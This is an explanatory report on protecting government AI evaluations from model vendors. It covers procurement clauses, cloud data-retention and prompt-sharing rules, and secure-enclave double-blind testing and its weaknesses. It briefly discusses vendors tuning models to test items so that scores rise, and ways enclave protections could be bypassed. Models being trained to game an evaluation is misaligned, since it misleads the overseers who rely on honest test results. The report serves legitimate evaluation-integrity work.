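The broadest rule is memorandum M-25-22, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It tells agencies to write AI contracts that permanently bar vendors from using nonpublic agency inputs and outputs to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. The memorandum applies only to agencies, so a vendor that offers a free trial has no duty under it. It also exempts national security systems, which include many military ones. A ban that covers only training would still let a vendor tune its system to do better on the test.

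The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts that other agencies can use, has turned much of this guidance into a contract clause. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, describes an early draft as GSA's response to the memorandum. GSA announced the final version on September 28, 2026, and it took effect on October 19, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. For now the clause is a class deviation, a change that an agency can make to its purchasing rules before formal rulemaking.

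According to Alston & Bird's summary, the June draft defined government data as everything the government submits to the model and everything the model generates under the contract. The final clause adds a term for records of use, "Government Usage Context", which Wiley (2026) describes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The term covers records that exist because the government used the model under the contract, if those records, individually or in combination, reveal how the government works or reasonably support a material inference about its nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities or methods.

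The billing ledger from the planning test nearly meets this definition because it reveals an upcoming purchase. Classifier scores are a less certain fit because GSA excluded "technical system-level generated information" from its definition of the model's outputs, and a vendor might argue that scores belong in that category. An evaluator should therefore name the scores in its own agreement. Because a definition alone doesn't restrict what a vendor does with usage records, the evaluator should also check which uses its contract prohibits.

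Several other parts of the clause would help an evaluator. It takes precedence over conflicting vendor policies and click-through terms, so it should still apply if an engineer accepts terms that allow 30-day logging. The contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours. It must also pass the clause on to subcontractors whose work on the model involves government data, which matters when an agency buys through a reseller. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, adds that the contractor has seven days to report a change that weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers materially worse. A test office would then know when its old scores no longer describe the model in use. The June draft also barred the use of government data for model training or commercial purposes, according to PubKGroup. GSA later revised the draft, so an office that depends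 on this ban should check the wording in its own contract.

The clause applies when the government procures a language model or a product in which one is a material feature. A free trial is not a procurement, but a paid trial probably is. If the army buys its 1,200 requests through a GSA contract that contains the clause, the clause should protect the prompts whether or not the army later buys the planning assistant.

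The clause may not cover tests run by contractors. It does not apply when a contractor uses a model only on its internal systems and does not deliver it to the government. A testing company that queries the model from its own account and hands over a written report could fit that description. Will notes that the contracting officer, the official who signs and manages the contract, can specify that the clause applies anyway. The test office should ask for this before the contractor opens an account.

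An older Defense Department clause on cloud computing services, long numbered DFARS 252.239-7010, forbids a contractor to access, use or disclose government data unless the contract specifically authorises it. The contractor may use "government-related data" only to manage the system that supports the government's data, unless the contracting officer agrees otherwise in writing. This term covers data that the contractor creates or obtains by storing, processing or communicating government data, which would seem to include classifier scores and request logs. It excludes the contractor's business records, such as financial records, so it may not cover a billing ledger.

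The cloud clause is in some ways closer to what an evaluator needs than the newer rules written for AI. It requires contractors to promptly report third parties' requests for the data, including warrants and subpoenas. They must also give the government access to staff and facilities for audits and inspections, and confirm at the end of the contract that they have disposed of the data. But the clause applies only as part of a contract for information technology services. If an officer tries a model on a vendor's free tier, the clause doesn't cover that trial, even if the Defense Department signs such a contract for the same model a month later.

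An American test office can close most of these gaps by running the test under a small purchase contract that includes the relevant clauses and names every contractor's account. If it isn't paying, it needs a separate evaluation agreement with the same protections. The American rules don't cover a British ministry, which would have to write its own terms but could borrow their definitions.

### A clause checklist

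The test office and the vendor should agree on at least the following points before the first query.

| Clause | What to ask for | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Cover every account, contractor, host and model version in the test, and override standard terms, including later changes | A contractor opens a new account and the vendor's ordinary terms apply to it |
| Metadata | Use times, volumes, token counts and classifier scores only to bill for and run the service, with a deletion date | Sales staff work out from a ledger that an army is about to buy |
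| Derived data | Apply the same limits to summaries, hashes, filter rules and new questions made from the test | The vendor deletes the prompts but keeps a summary of all 600 |
| Flagged content | Send flags to a named official at the test office; no storage or human review without consent, unless the law requires it | The vendor keeps 140 of the 200 hacking tasks for two years |
| Staff access | Limit access to named people who do not develop models, and log each time they use it | An analyst tells a colleague on the next model about the jammer questions |
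| Training and tuning | Forbid changes to models or filters based on the items, answers or results, except for items the evaluator releases for repair | The next model practises on similar problems and its score rises |
| Notice of legal demands | Give notice before disclosure and within one day of a preservation order, where the law allows | The evaluator keeps sending prompts to a server that must now save them |
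| Audit rights | Give the evaluator access to server settings, access logs and staff for a fixed time after the test | The evaluator has a promise but cannot check it |
| Deletion evidence | Provide a signed list of every place that held test data, including backups and subcontractors, with deletion dates | The vendor clears its main log and overlooks an uploaded manual |
| Remedy | Agree on a fixed payment for each exposed item, a right to stop the test, and a duty to report exposure | The army cannot prove what a leak cost it and recovers nothing |

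The clause on flagged content is likely to cause the most argument. A vendor can't sign away its legal duties, and it reasonably worries that someone might steal the evaluator's key and use the account for a real attack. A compromise would let the classifiers run but have the vendor telephone a named official before anyone reads or saves a flagged prompt. If the official confirms that the prompt belongs to the test, the vendor discards it. If nobody answers within an agreed time, the vendor suspends the key. The test might lose a day, but the items would stay private. The vendor would still learn that something had triggered a weapons or hacking classifier, so this arrangement works better when the test's general subject is already known.

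The ban on tuning needs an exception because evaluators often want a vendor to fix what they find. The army could divide its hacking tasks into two groups before the test. Afterward, it would give the vendor the tasks the model failed from one group to help it repair the weakness, and use the other group to check the repair. This works only if the vendor has kept nothing from the second group, so the exception depends on the storage and staff access clauses. The contract can also bar anyone who reads test items from the teams that train the model and its filters until the evaluator has finished the next round.

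The remedy for a leak is easy to neglect because both sides expect the test to go well. Without an agreed sum, the army would have to show how much the leak had cost it, and a higher score the next year would be weak evidence because the model could also have improved. If each prompt takes four hours to write and check at $100 an hour, replacing all 600 would cost $240,000, and a payment of $400 for each exposed prompt would be easy to justify. American courts generally enforce a fixed sum if it was a reasonable estimate of the harm, but may refuse if it looks like a penalty, so the test office should keep a record of its writing costs. The payment would cover new prompts, but the vendor would still know that the army has trouble planning ferry crossings. For that kind of disclosure, the right to stop the test is more useful, provided that the vendor has to report the exposure quickly.

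A vendor that wants the army's business may accept most of the list, while one with many customers may offer only its standard contract. If the vendor refuses the clauses on flagged content or tuning, the army can still run the test, but it should assume the vendor may have kept every prompt and budget for replacements. If the vendor refuses to limit metadata, new prompts won't help, because the pattern of requests would reveal the same purchase plans. The army could instead send the prompts through an account it shares with other government offices, or spread them over several months.

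## Choosing between a shared API and a dedicated instance

An evaluator that can't get the terms it wants from a vendor may still be able to change where the model runs. It can rent the model through a cloud company, reserve capacity for itself, or ask for an installation that the vendor can't reach. Sellers may call any of these "dedicated", but that often means only that the evaluator is separated from other customers. An evaluator that wants to hide its test from the vendor has to ask who operates the software that serves the model and where that software sends its logs and alerts.

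### Four meanings of "dedicated"

With reserved capacity, the customer pays for a guaranteed amount of processing. Google Cloud sells this for a fixed fee as provisioned throughput, and the requests go to the same managed service as other customers' requests. Because Google guarantees throughput rather than particular machines, this may not be a dedicated instance in the strict sense of a copy of the model running on capacity reserved for one customer. Neither provisioned throughput nor a dedicated instance run by the vendor reduces what the vendor sees.

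A separate customer environment has its own account, permissions, storage and network boundary. In Microsoft Foundry, the Azure cloud's service for AI models, a customer can put its Claude resource on a private network, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. The private network keeps outsiders off the army's connection, but the prompts still go to a service that Anthropic operates.

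A government region is a group of data centres that a cloud company keeps separate from its commercial ones and staffs with people who meet nationality and vetting requirements. The AI vendor's own staff and classifiers may or may not be inside the region.

A disconnected installation has no network link to the vendor or the cloud company, so information leaves only if someone carries it out. A technician who comes to repair the machine could do that. Google offers its Gemini models in disconnected installations through Google Distributed Cloud.

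The table gives typical answers, and a contract can change any of them.

| Arrangement | Who administers the machines | Who can read memory and logs | Who holds the keys | What goes out | How updates come in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared API, with or without reserved capacity | Vendor or host | Their authorised staff | Vendor or host; sometimes the customer, for stored data | Usage data, safety scores, sometimes full logs | Vendor or host installs them |
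| Separate customer environment | Vendor or host runs the model; customer runs its own storage | The same staff for the model; customer for its own logs | Customer, for its own storage | Much the same as above | Vendor or host installs them |
| Government region | Host's vetted staff, perhaps with cleared vendor staff | The same people | Host or government | Depends on the contract | Often later, after approval |
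| Disconnected installation | Government staff or a cleared contractor | The same people | Government | Nothing by network | Someone carries them in |

### Who holds the prompts on each cloud

Different companies can handle the prompts sent to the same model, depending on the cloud product, and the product names make this easy to miss. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the data processor for Amazon Bedrock, meaning it handles prompts on the customer's behalf, but Anthropic is the data processor for Claude Platform on AWS. Google also sells both a Google-managed and an Anthropic-managed version of Claude. The Anthropic-managed version uses Google credentials and billing, so a purchasing officer could easily pick the wrong one.

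Bedrock has the clearest rules. AWS's *Data retention* lists its settings in order. Under "none", the strictest, AWS writes no prompts or answers to lasting storage and gives none to the vendor. Under "aws_review", AWS may keep them and have its own staff read them. Each model has a minimum setting, and Bedrock refuses requests from accounts set below it. The minimum for Claude Opus 4.8 is "none", and AWS keeps nothing from it even if the account allows more. The minimum for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 is "aws_review", so AWS holds their prompts and answers for up to 30 days but doesn't send them to Anthropic.

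AWS at first required customers to accept a setting called "provider_data_share", which sent their prompts and answers to Anthropic for 30 days' retention and human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (June 2026). With every earlier model, this data had stayed inside AWS. AWS now describes the setting as a legacy one and says it doesn't share content with vendors "today". An account that still has the old setting works as before, but its owner has given AWS permission to share content if it ever resumes doing so. An evaluator should switch such an account to "aws_review" in each AWS region it uses, because the setting doesn't carry over between regions.

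AWS describes Bedrock as having "zero operator access", a design meant to keep its staff from accessing customers' data, but abuse detection is an exception. According to the European Sovereign Cloud edition of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, humans review Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic only if a classifier has flagged it. Customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards get zero data retention for these two models until December 31, 2026, so later tests may not be covered. If AWS suspects misuse, it emails the address on the account and may suspend access if nobody answers, so a test office should register an address that someone reads.

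Anthropic runs Claude on Foundry under either hosting option. "Hosted on Azure" means Anthropic's service runs on Microsoft's machines, and "Hosted on Anthropic" means it runs on Anthropic's own infrastructure. The Azure option covers only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, so anyone who tests a Fable model through Foundry sends the prompts to Anthropic's infrastructure. With Azure hosting, Anthropic stores retained prompts on Azure but keeps classifier scores, identifiers and usage data on its own systems. For the army's planning test, Anthropic would get roughly the billing ledger described earlier, plus safety scores.

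In July, InfoQ (2026) reported, citing Microsoft's documentation, that flagged content could leave Azure for review by Anthropic. Anthropic now says that it stores this content on Azure, still for its own review, so only the storage location seems to have changed. For models that Microsoft hosts itself, by contrast, Microsoft is the data processor and manages the infrastructure.

| Route to Claude | Who runs the model | Where retained prompts are | Who may review them |
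|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Google-managed | Google | Google, outside the customer's account | Google, and probably Anthropic |
| Foundry, hosted on Azure (no Fable models) | Anthropic | Azure | Anthropic |
| Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |

The rules for OpenAI's models also differ between clouds. Bedrock keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days. By default, Google keeps every prompt, file and answer from the main GPT models for the same period, in storage that Google owns in the United States, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. At the invented 1% flag rate used earlier, Bedrock would hold 6 of the army's 600 planning prompts and Google would hold all 600. Google can switch this logging off for a project, but OpenAI has to approve the request first,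 even if the customer already has zero data retention with OpenAI directly. An army that chose Google to keep its distance from OpenAI would therefore still need OpenAI's approval to turn off the logging.

Renting from a host also gives the prompts to another company with its own interests. Google, for example, develops models that compete with Claude and GPT, so its product teams would be interested in a government test comparing them.

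### Whether Google shares prompts with Anthropic

Anthropic says that retained data stays with the host on both Bedrock and Google's platform. This now matches what AWS says about Bedrock, but it is harder to reconcile with the data sharing that Google Cloud requires for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its set-up steps for Fable 5, Google Cloud tells customers to switch on this sharing for each location where the model runs. While it is on, Google Cloud shares the logged requests and answers with the vendor in real time. Google Cloud says some vendors require this so that their trust and safety teams can look for abuse.

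The two statements can both be true if Anthropic reads the logs in storage that Google hosts, but then Anthropic's assurance covers only where the data is.

Google's instructions could also be out of date. The sentence that requires sharing mentions only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Google probably wrote it in June, when AWS had a similar rule that it has since dropped. But Google has revised the same page since August in a way that suggests the requirement still applies. In August, the page said that Google ran the tools that search these logs for abuse, and it now says that "Google and Model Providers" run them. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, customers also agree that Anthropic may retain and review data from these models, expressly including when they are used through a cloud platform.

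An evaluator should assume that Anthropic can read whatever it sends to a Fable model through Google, unless both companies deny it in writing. It can also query which vendor, if any, its Google project shares logs with. Sending Fable 5.2 a harmless question with sharing switched off would show whether Google enforces the sharing requirement for that model. Google blocks sharing by default for projects inside a VPC Service Controls perimeter, a boundary that restricts where their data can go, and lifts the block only through a support case.

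Under Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, the customer instructs Google to store prompts and answers outside the customer's account and to review them with software or, where necessary, people. The addendum overrides conflicting parts of the customer's agreement with Google, so a ministry that accepts it could lose strict retention terms it had negotiated.

### US government regions

An American test office can't assume that any of this holds in a government region. AWS warns that services vary by region, and the European edition of its abuse-detection rules lists Fable 5 and 5.1 but not 5.2, although its general retention rules cover all three. A US-only deployment is not the same as a government region. Foundry's "US Data Zone" keeps the computation in the United States, but it is a commercial service that Anthropic runs.

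The office should get the terms for the exact region it would use and find out which models are available there, whether the vendor's classifiers run there, who reads flagged prompts, and whether any scores leave the region. The answers can differ even between classified systems, as they do for Claude Gov and OpenAI's classified deployment.

### What customer-managed keys protect

A cloud company normally encrypts stored data with keys that it creates and holds. With customer-managed keys, the customer controls the keys instead, usually through a key service in the same cloud. If the army stores its bridging manual this way, the storage system has to call the key service whenever it opens the file, and the army can see each time this happens. After the test, the army can revoke the key, which makes the stored manual unreadable even if the host forgets to delete it.

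The key does not protect the manual while the model is using it, because the service has to decrypt the relevant pages first. Those pages are then held in memory as readable text, just as on a shared API.

The key also protects only the copies that the host encrypts with it. Google doesn't use customers' keys for its abuse-monitoring logs or for its durable cache, which saves data computed from Gemini prompts to disk for up to 24 hours when memory runs short. An administrator can turn that cache off for a project, but may not know that it is on by default. If the army tested Fable 5 through Google and revoked its key on the last day, its manual would become unreadable, but for up to 30 days Google could still read logged prompts that quoted it.

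Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would put the monitoring log under the customer's key. A bank quoted in Anthropic's announcement says, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Anthropic's software has to read the log to find patterns in it, so the customer has to let it decrypt the log. The key then controls who can open the log later, and the customer can end that access.

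### Cost, delay and missing features

Reserved capacity is poor value for a short test. One unit processes 685 tokens per second on Gemini 4 Hydrogen, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, so it could read the army's 600 prompts, which total 300,000 tokens, in a little over seven minutes. If the answers took ten times as much capacity as the prompts, the whole test would last about 80 minutes, and the army would have paid a fixed fee for capacity that then sat idle.

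A dedicated instance can also mean an older model. On the Google-managed version of Claude, reserved capacity requires a regional endpoint, an address that keeps requests in one named region. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* says these endpoints serve only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, and cost 10% more than the global endpoint. Ordinary commercial clouds can still offer new models quickly. Google offered Fable 5.2 on November 9, the day Anthropic added it to its list of Covered Models. Longer delays are more likely in government regions and disconnected installations, where someone has to approve and install each version.

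How much a delay matters depends on the purpose of the test. An institute that wants to know whether the newest model can help attackers learns little from testing a six-month-old copy, because attackers can use the new one. The army only needs to test the version its staff officers will use, even if that is an older model running in a government region.

Isolated versions often lack features, which is inconvenient but can protect an evaluator from its own mistakes. A Claude deployment hosted on Azure doesn't support file uploads or Anthropic's code execution tool, and it returns an error if a program tries to use them. On Anthropic's own API, both work even under zero data retention, and they leave data behind. For a few bland prompts drawn from public manuals, the shared API with zero data retention may be good enough, and the money a dedicated instance would cost would be better spent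 on writing new test items.

### Whether the tested copy matches the deployed one

The army learns little from a private test if its officers later use a different setup. The weights may be the same while the filters, tools, standing instructions or length limits differ. On Foundry, for example, deployments hosted on Azure have only the basic versions of Claude's web search. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, detects Azure hosting and adjusts its features. An agent could therefore score differently on the two hosting options, even with a model of the same name. If the planning assistant did well because it could run a short program on Anthropic's machines to schedule ferries, it might do worse after a move to Azure.

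Records may not show whether a test used a shared API or a dedicated instance. In Google's request logs, the model version field often contains only "default" for Gemini models. On Foundry, customers can give a deployment any name, so a test report that records only this name doesn't identify the model or the hosting option.

The army can compare two copies by sending both the same prompts. It should write disposable prompts for this, since sending its held-out items to the vendor's shared API would give away what the isolated copy was protecting. Suppose it sends 600 and each copy gets about 60% right. If the army compares only the totals, treating them as two separate tests, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 5 points. It can detect much smaller differences by matching the answers prompt by prompt. If one copy is right and the other wrong on 5% of the prompts, chance would rarely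 produce a net gap larger than

1.96 × √(0.05/600) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

Models often answer the same question differently when asked twice, so the army should first send the whole set to one copy twice to see how much its answers normally vary. The set should also include requests that a safety filter might block, such as one for the route around a minefield, because two copies can plan equally well but refuse different requests.

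Two copies of a model match only until one of them changes. On a shared service, the vendor or host may update the filters without changing the model's name. A disconnected copy is the easiest to keep matched because it stays as it was tested until someone installs a new version. But it misses any safety fixes in the meantime, and the army has to repeat the comparison after every update it installs.

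## Running a test inside a secure enclave

Whoever runs the model can read the prompts in memory, even on a dedicated instance, and vendors rarely lend their weights to evaluators to run themselves. A secure enclave is meant to protect both sides' secrets. The vendor loads its weights, the evaluator loads its questions, and neither can see the other's.

On August 27, 2026, Google announced that outside evaluators had tested a proprietary Gemini model inside a secure enclave. This setup probably kept the test questions out of Google's ordinary logs. It protected them much less against a deliberate attempt by Google to read them, because Google supplied the model, the cloud and part of the checking.

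### What each side wants to hide

Bucknall and colleagues call this difficulty the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. In slightly different notation, let P(V) and P(E) be the information that the vendor and the evaluator each want to keep private, and let R(V) and R(E) be the information or access that each needs. A mutual privacy problem exists if P(V) ∩ R(E) and P(E) ∩ R(V) are both non-empty, meaning that each side needs something the other wants to keep private.

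In the army's planning test, P(V) includes the weights, the model's architecture and how its filters work. The army doesn't need to read the weights, but it needs the model to run and wants to know which version it is testing. The vendor doesn't really need the ferry problems, but it may want assurance that the army is staying within the agreed limits and guarding the model properly. The easiest way to get that assurance is to watch the test.

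Bucknall and colleagues argue that earlier proposals mostly protected the vendor. Some used zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement about data without revealing the data, but assumed the vendor could see the whole audit. Evaluators also have little bargaining power while testing is voluntary, because a vendor that dislikes their terms can refuse to take part.

One objection to secret tests is that outsiders can't tell whether they are any good. Bucknall and colleagues suggest accrediting evaluators, and reserving the most secrecy for tests that involve national security. Another objection is that vendors know their own models best and could help. After an audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic's staff concluded that they could have helped it find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could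 get much of that benefit from deeper access to the model, though they might spend time rediscovering what the vendor already knew. An army choosing between products has less reason to want the vendor's help, since the vendor also wants the sale.

### Five ways to divide the trust

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can run a private test under five arrangements. The evaluator can trust the vendor and use its API, as most governments do. The vendor can release the weights and trust the evaluator to run the test correctly. Both can give their secrets to a third party. They can also use an enclave or secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method in which the two sides' machines exchange random-looking messages to compute the result without either side revealing its data.

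Multi-party computation requires the least trust in anyone's hardware, but it is very slow and requires a lot of data transfer. Rajore and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, with 5,153 text samples. Each sample took 0.0530 seconds on an ordinary machine run by a trusted third party and 0.0535 seconds in an enclave, about 1% longer. With multi-party computation, each sample took 12.3 seconds, about 230 times as long as on the ordinary machine, and the two sides had to exchange roughly 199,000 gigabytes.

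At that rate, the army's 600 prompts would take two hours and 23,000 gigabytes, even with a 7-billion-parameter model and samples much shorter than a planning problem. The method also requires both sides to know the model's architecture, and its most efficient versions assume that both sides run the agreed code faithfully. An enclave avoids nearly all the extra computing, but both sides have to trust the chipmaker and the software inside.

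*TRUCE* also partly addresses the worry that a secret test may be bad. An auditor checks 100 items chosen at random. If fewer than 95% of all the items were good, the chance that all 100 would pass is below 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Before the audit, the evaluator makes a cryptographic commitment to every item, which fixes the item's content without revealing it. The enclave can then check that the items it receives match the commitments, so the evaluator can't show the auditor one test and run another. Because the auditor reads 100 items, an army would probably choose someone from another part of its own government.

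### How an enclave protects a test

Memory encryption keeps the host from reading the enclave's data. When an enclave starts, the processor creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave puts in memory. The processor destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it writes to disk. A test problem still has to be readable while the chip is working on it, but someone who logged in as the machine's administrator or took out the memory modules should find only scrambled data.

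Encryption doesn't help if the program inside the enclave sends the prompts to the vendor, so the evaluator has to know which program is running. A measurement identifies a piece of software by a hash taken as the machine loads it. Each layer of software measures the next before starting it, from the firmware through the operating system to the application.

Attestation delivers these measurements to the evaluator in a signed report. The signing key derives from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and anyone can use the manufacturer's published certificates to check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The evaluator sends a random number with its request, and the report must contain that number, so the host can't reply with an old report. The report also includes a public key that the enclave created when it started. The evaluator uses that key to set up an encrypted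 connection, so its prompts go to the enclave it has just checked.

A measurement shows that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not what the program does. To let others check this, the developers publish the source code and make the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles it gets the same file, bit for bit, and therefore the same measurement. The army's engineers can read the source, build it and compare its measurement with the enclave's. They can also rely on other people's rebuilds, since one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program.

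The chip's own firmware is an exception because it is closed source, so the evaluator has to trust the manufacturer. But the attestation report is tied to the firmware's version, which lets the evaluator refuse a machine with old firmware. Every customer gets the same firmware, so a host can't prepare a special version for one of them.

A genuine report can still describe a badly designed program. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask et al.) gives the example of an enclave whose software allows remote logins, so an administrator could change the code after the evaluator had received a valid report.

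The enclave described so far protects one customer from its host, but a double-blind test has two customers who also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues explain the idea with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. The millionaires start an enclave with a short public program, check its measurement, and send in their balances. The program outputs the name of the richer one, deletes everything and shuts down.

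An AI test is harder because the code is secret too. The vendor's inference code, which runs the model, contains trade secrets, and the evaluator may want to hide how it scores the answers. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an allow-list, such as one that adds two tables of numbers. These functions can't send data out of the enclave, so the army could accept code it can't fully read.

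### The procedure, step by step

The procedure in *Double Blind Evals* runs on PySyft, open-source software from OpenMined. Applied to the army's planning test, it would go as follows.

1. The vendor gathers its weights and inference code, and the army gathers its prompts and scoring code. They agree to run the test.
2. One of them rents an enclave and starts it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
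3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed measurements and checks them.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each side uploads a mock version. The vendor's mock is a fake model with the same interface as the real one, and the army's is a set of invented prompts in the right format. Each side uses the other's mock to finish its own code. They can skip this step if a standard interface will do.
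5. Each side uploads its real material and its code, with any secret passages blacked out.
6. Each side reviews the other's redacted code, along with a statement that the hidden parts call only allowed functions, and approves or refuses it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever of them they have chosen. They then shut the enclave down.

The mock prompts need as much care as the real ones. If the army's mock contained fields for bridge loads and ferry times, it would reveal the software's purpose before the test began. The enclave hides the real questions, but the vendor still learns who is testing its model and roughly when, because it has to take part.

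### The Gemini pilot and its predecessor

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, was the first evaluator to complete the procedure with a proprietary model. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, on part of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The test ran in Google's cloud, on a machine with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the answers, which its own staff judged.

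Singapore's AI safety institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts, designed to elicit content harmful in Singapore in particular. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

These pilots show that organisations with real secrets can complete the procedure. They show little about how well it performs, because Trask and colleagues report no scores, number of prompts or running time. Their figure for the computing overhead, less than 5%, comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article. People from all the participating organisations co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent assessment.

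*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes in detail an earlier trial, run in 2024 by the UK's AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined. The trial was a rehearsal that used only public material. GPT-2, an old public model from OpenAI, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset called CAMEL-bio replaced AISI's secret questions.

| | 2024 trial | 2026 AVERI pilot |
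|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, proprietary |
| Test items | Five public rows | AILuminate prompts that no model had seen |
| Vendor | Anthropic | Google |
| Cloud host | Microsoft | Google |
| Chips | AMD processor, NVIDIA H100 | Intel processor, NVIDIA H100 |
| Attestation service | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google, with NVIDIA's software for the H100 |

Writing, approving and running the 2024 test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Loading the material, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, give a looser figure of under two hours for the run and add that Anthropic could read AISI's evaluation code. Trask and colleagues note in their 2024 account that the outside researcher could see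 the model's full architecture. The redaction step in the newer procedure is meant to prevent both disclosures.

Human work still takes up most of the time. Trask and colleagues now identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing. An army comparing several models would have to repeat both steps with each vendor.

### Whether Google could have read the prompts

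Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" and that cryptography can verify this. The technical paper, which Isaac, Messing and Lum also helped write, describes several weaknesses that make the claim too strong.

The most serious limitation is that the allow-list couldn't cover all the code. Gemini's inference code uses proprietary components, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it. The team judged that replacing these components with open-source ones would take too much engineering. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement. Code that only Google had read therefore handled the prompts in readable form. The model server didn't need the network to answer a prompt, because it communicated with the rest of the software through a local connection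 inside the machine. That is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the hidden code couldn't use the network.

AVERI could not fully check the operating system either. Google publishes the system's source code and expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But each build takes private signing keys as an input, so nobody outside Google can produce an identical copy and compare the hashes. AVERI had to trust that the running system matched the published source.

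Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the pilot's attestation report, so part of the evidence that Google was running the right software came from Google. In the general procedure, each side verifies the report for itself and doesn't have to rely on a central service.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that cheating is still possible in an enclave if the host and the chipmaker collude, but a user who thinks this unlikely can be confident in the result. That assumption is sensible when the host has no interest in the test, as in 2024, when the host was Microsoft, which had supplied neither the model nor the questions. In 2026, the host was also the vendor, so the company with the best access to the machine had a reason to want the prompts. Google might not even have needed a chipmaker's help to cheat in the pilot, because it might have been able to exploit its uninspected code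 or its role in verification.

There is no evidence that Google did any of this, and it would have taken deliberate effort by people who were trying to prove that the method works. The pilot protects fairly well against accidental leaks, since the prompts never passed through Google's usual API. But a government that wants to keep its interests secret from a vendor would still have to rely largely on trust, as it would with a good contract.

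An evaluator could get stronger assurance by asking for a host that is independent of the vendor. Google, for example, would then have to load Gemini's weights onto a competitor's machines, such as Microsoft's, and trust an enclave to protect them. Google might refuse, and the evaluator would then learn something about how far Google trusts the technology. It also matters that the host and the chipmaker are separate companies, but the prototype in *Attestable Audits* (2025) ran AI benchmarks in AWS's Nitro Enclaves, where AWS both hosts the machines and designs the hardware.

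A valid attestation report also doesn't by itself show that the weights being tested belong to the model on sale. As Trask and colleagues describe it, the chain of measurements covers the software, from the firmware to the application, while the weights arrive later as private data. The program inside the enclave could compute a hash of the weights and release it with the results, giving the evaluator a fixed identifier to compare with later versions. The evaluator would still need some way to confirm that the public service uses the weights with that hash.

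### Flaws in enclave software and hardware

Even an honest host can make mistakes that defeat an enclave. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's audit of an AI service that Meta runs in enclaves for WhatsApp. The auditors found 28 issues, eight of them severe enough that an attacker might have bypassed the privacy guarantees. In one, the system loaded configuration files after taking the measurement, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used those files to make the enclave run extra code without changing the measurement. The firm also explains how the notable problems were fixed.

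An evaluator's engineers should therefore ask both what the measurement covers and what enters the enclave afterward. When NCC Group (2025) reviewed another Google service that uses enclaves, it also checked whether a crash could expose private data and which outgoing connections the system allowed. Both checks apply to a model test. A crash report containing a prompt, for example, would be the kind of accidental leak that the enclave is supposed to prevent.

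Researchers have also attacked the chips. *Attestable Audits* cites side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing, along with active attacks and a 2025 attack based on memory aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same place in memory. The manufacturers have issued firmware updates for some flaws. Some attacks published in 2025 require someone to attach equipment to the machine, and Intel and AMD replied to these that their enclaves are not designed to stop physical attacks.

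That limit is reasonable for a bank worried about hackers in other countries, who can't open the server, but it is less reassuring for an evaluator whose vendor owns the data centre. An independent host would also help with this, because the vendor's staff couldn't enter the building. For flaws that an update can fix, the evaluator should decide before the test which firmware version it will accept, then check the attestation report for that version on the day.

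### Large models and agents

The pilot's model fitted on one H100, but the models that governments most want to test probably don't. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 1,000 gigabytes, so it takes at least 13 H100s just to store them. Those processors have to exchange data constantly, and the connections between them need encryption too. Trask and colleagues warned in their 2024 account that even the timing of this traffic could reveal proprietary information about the model.

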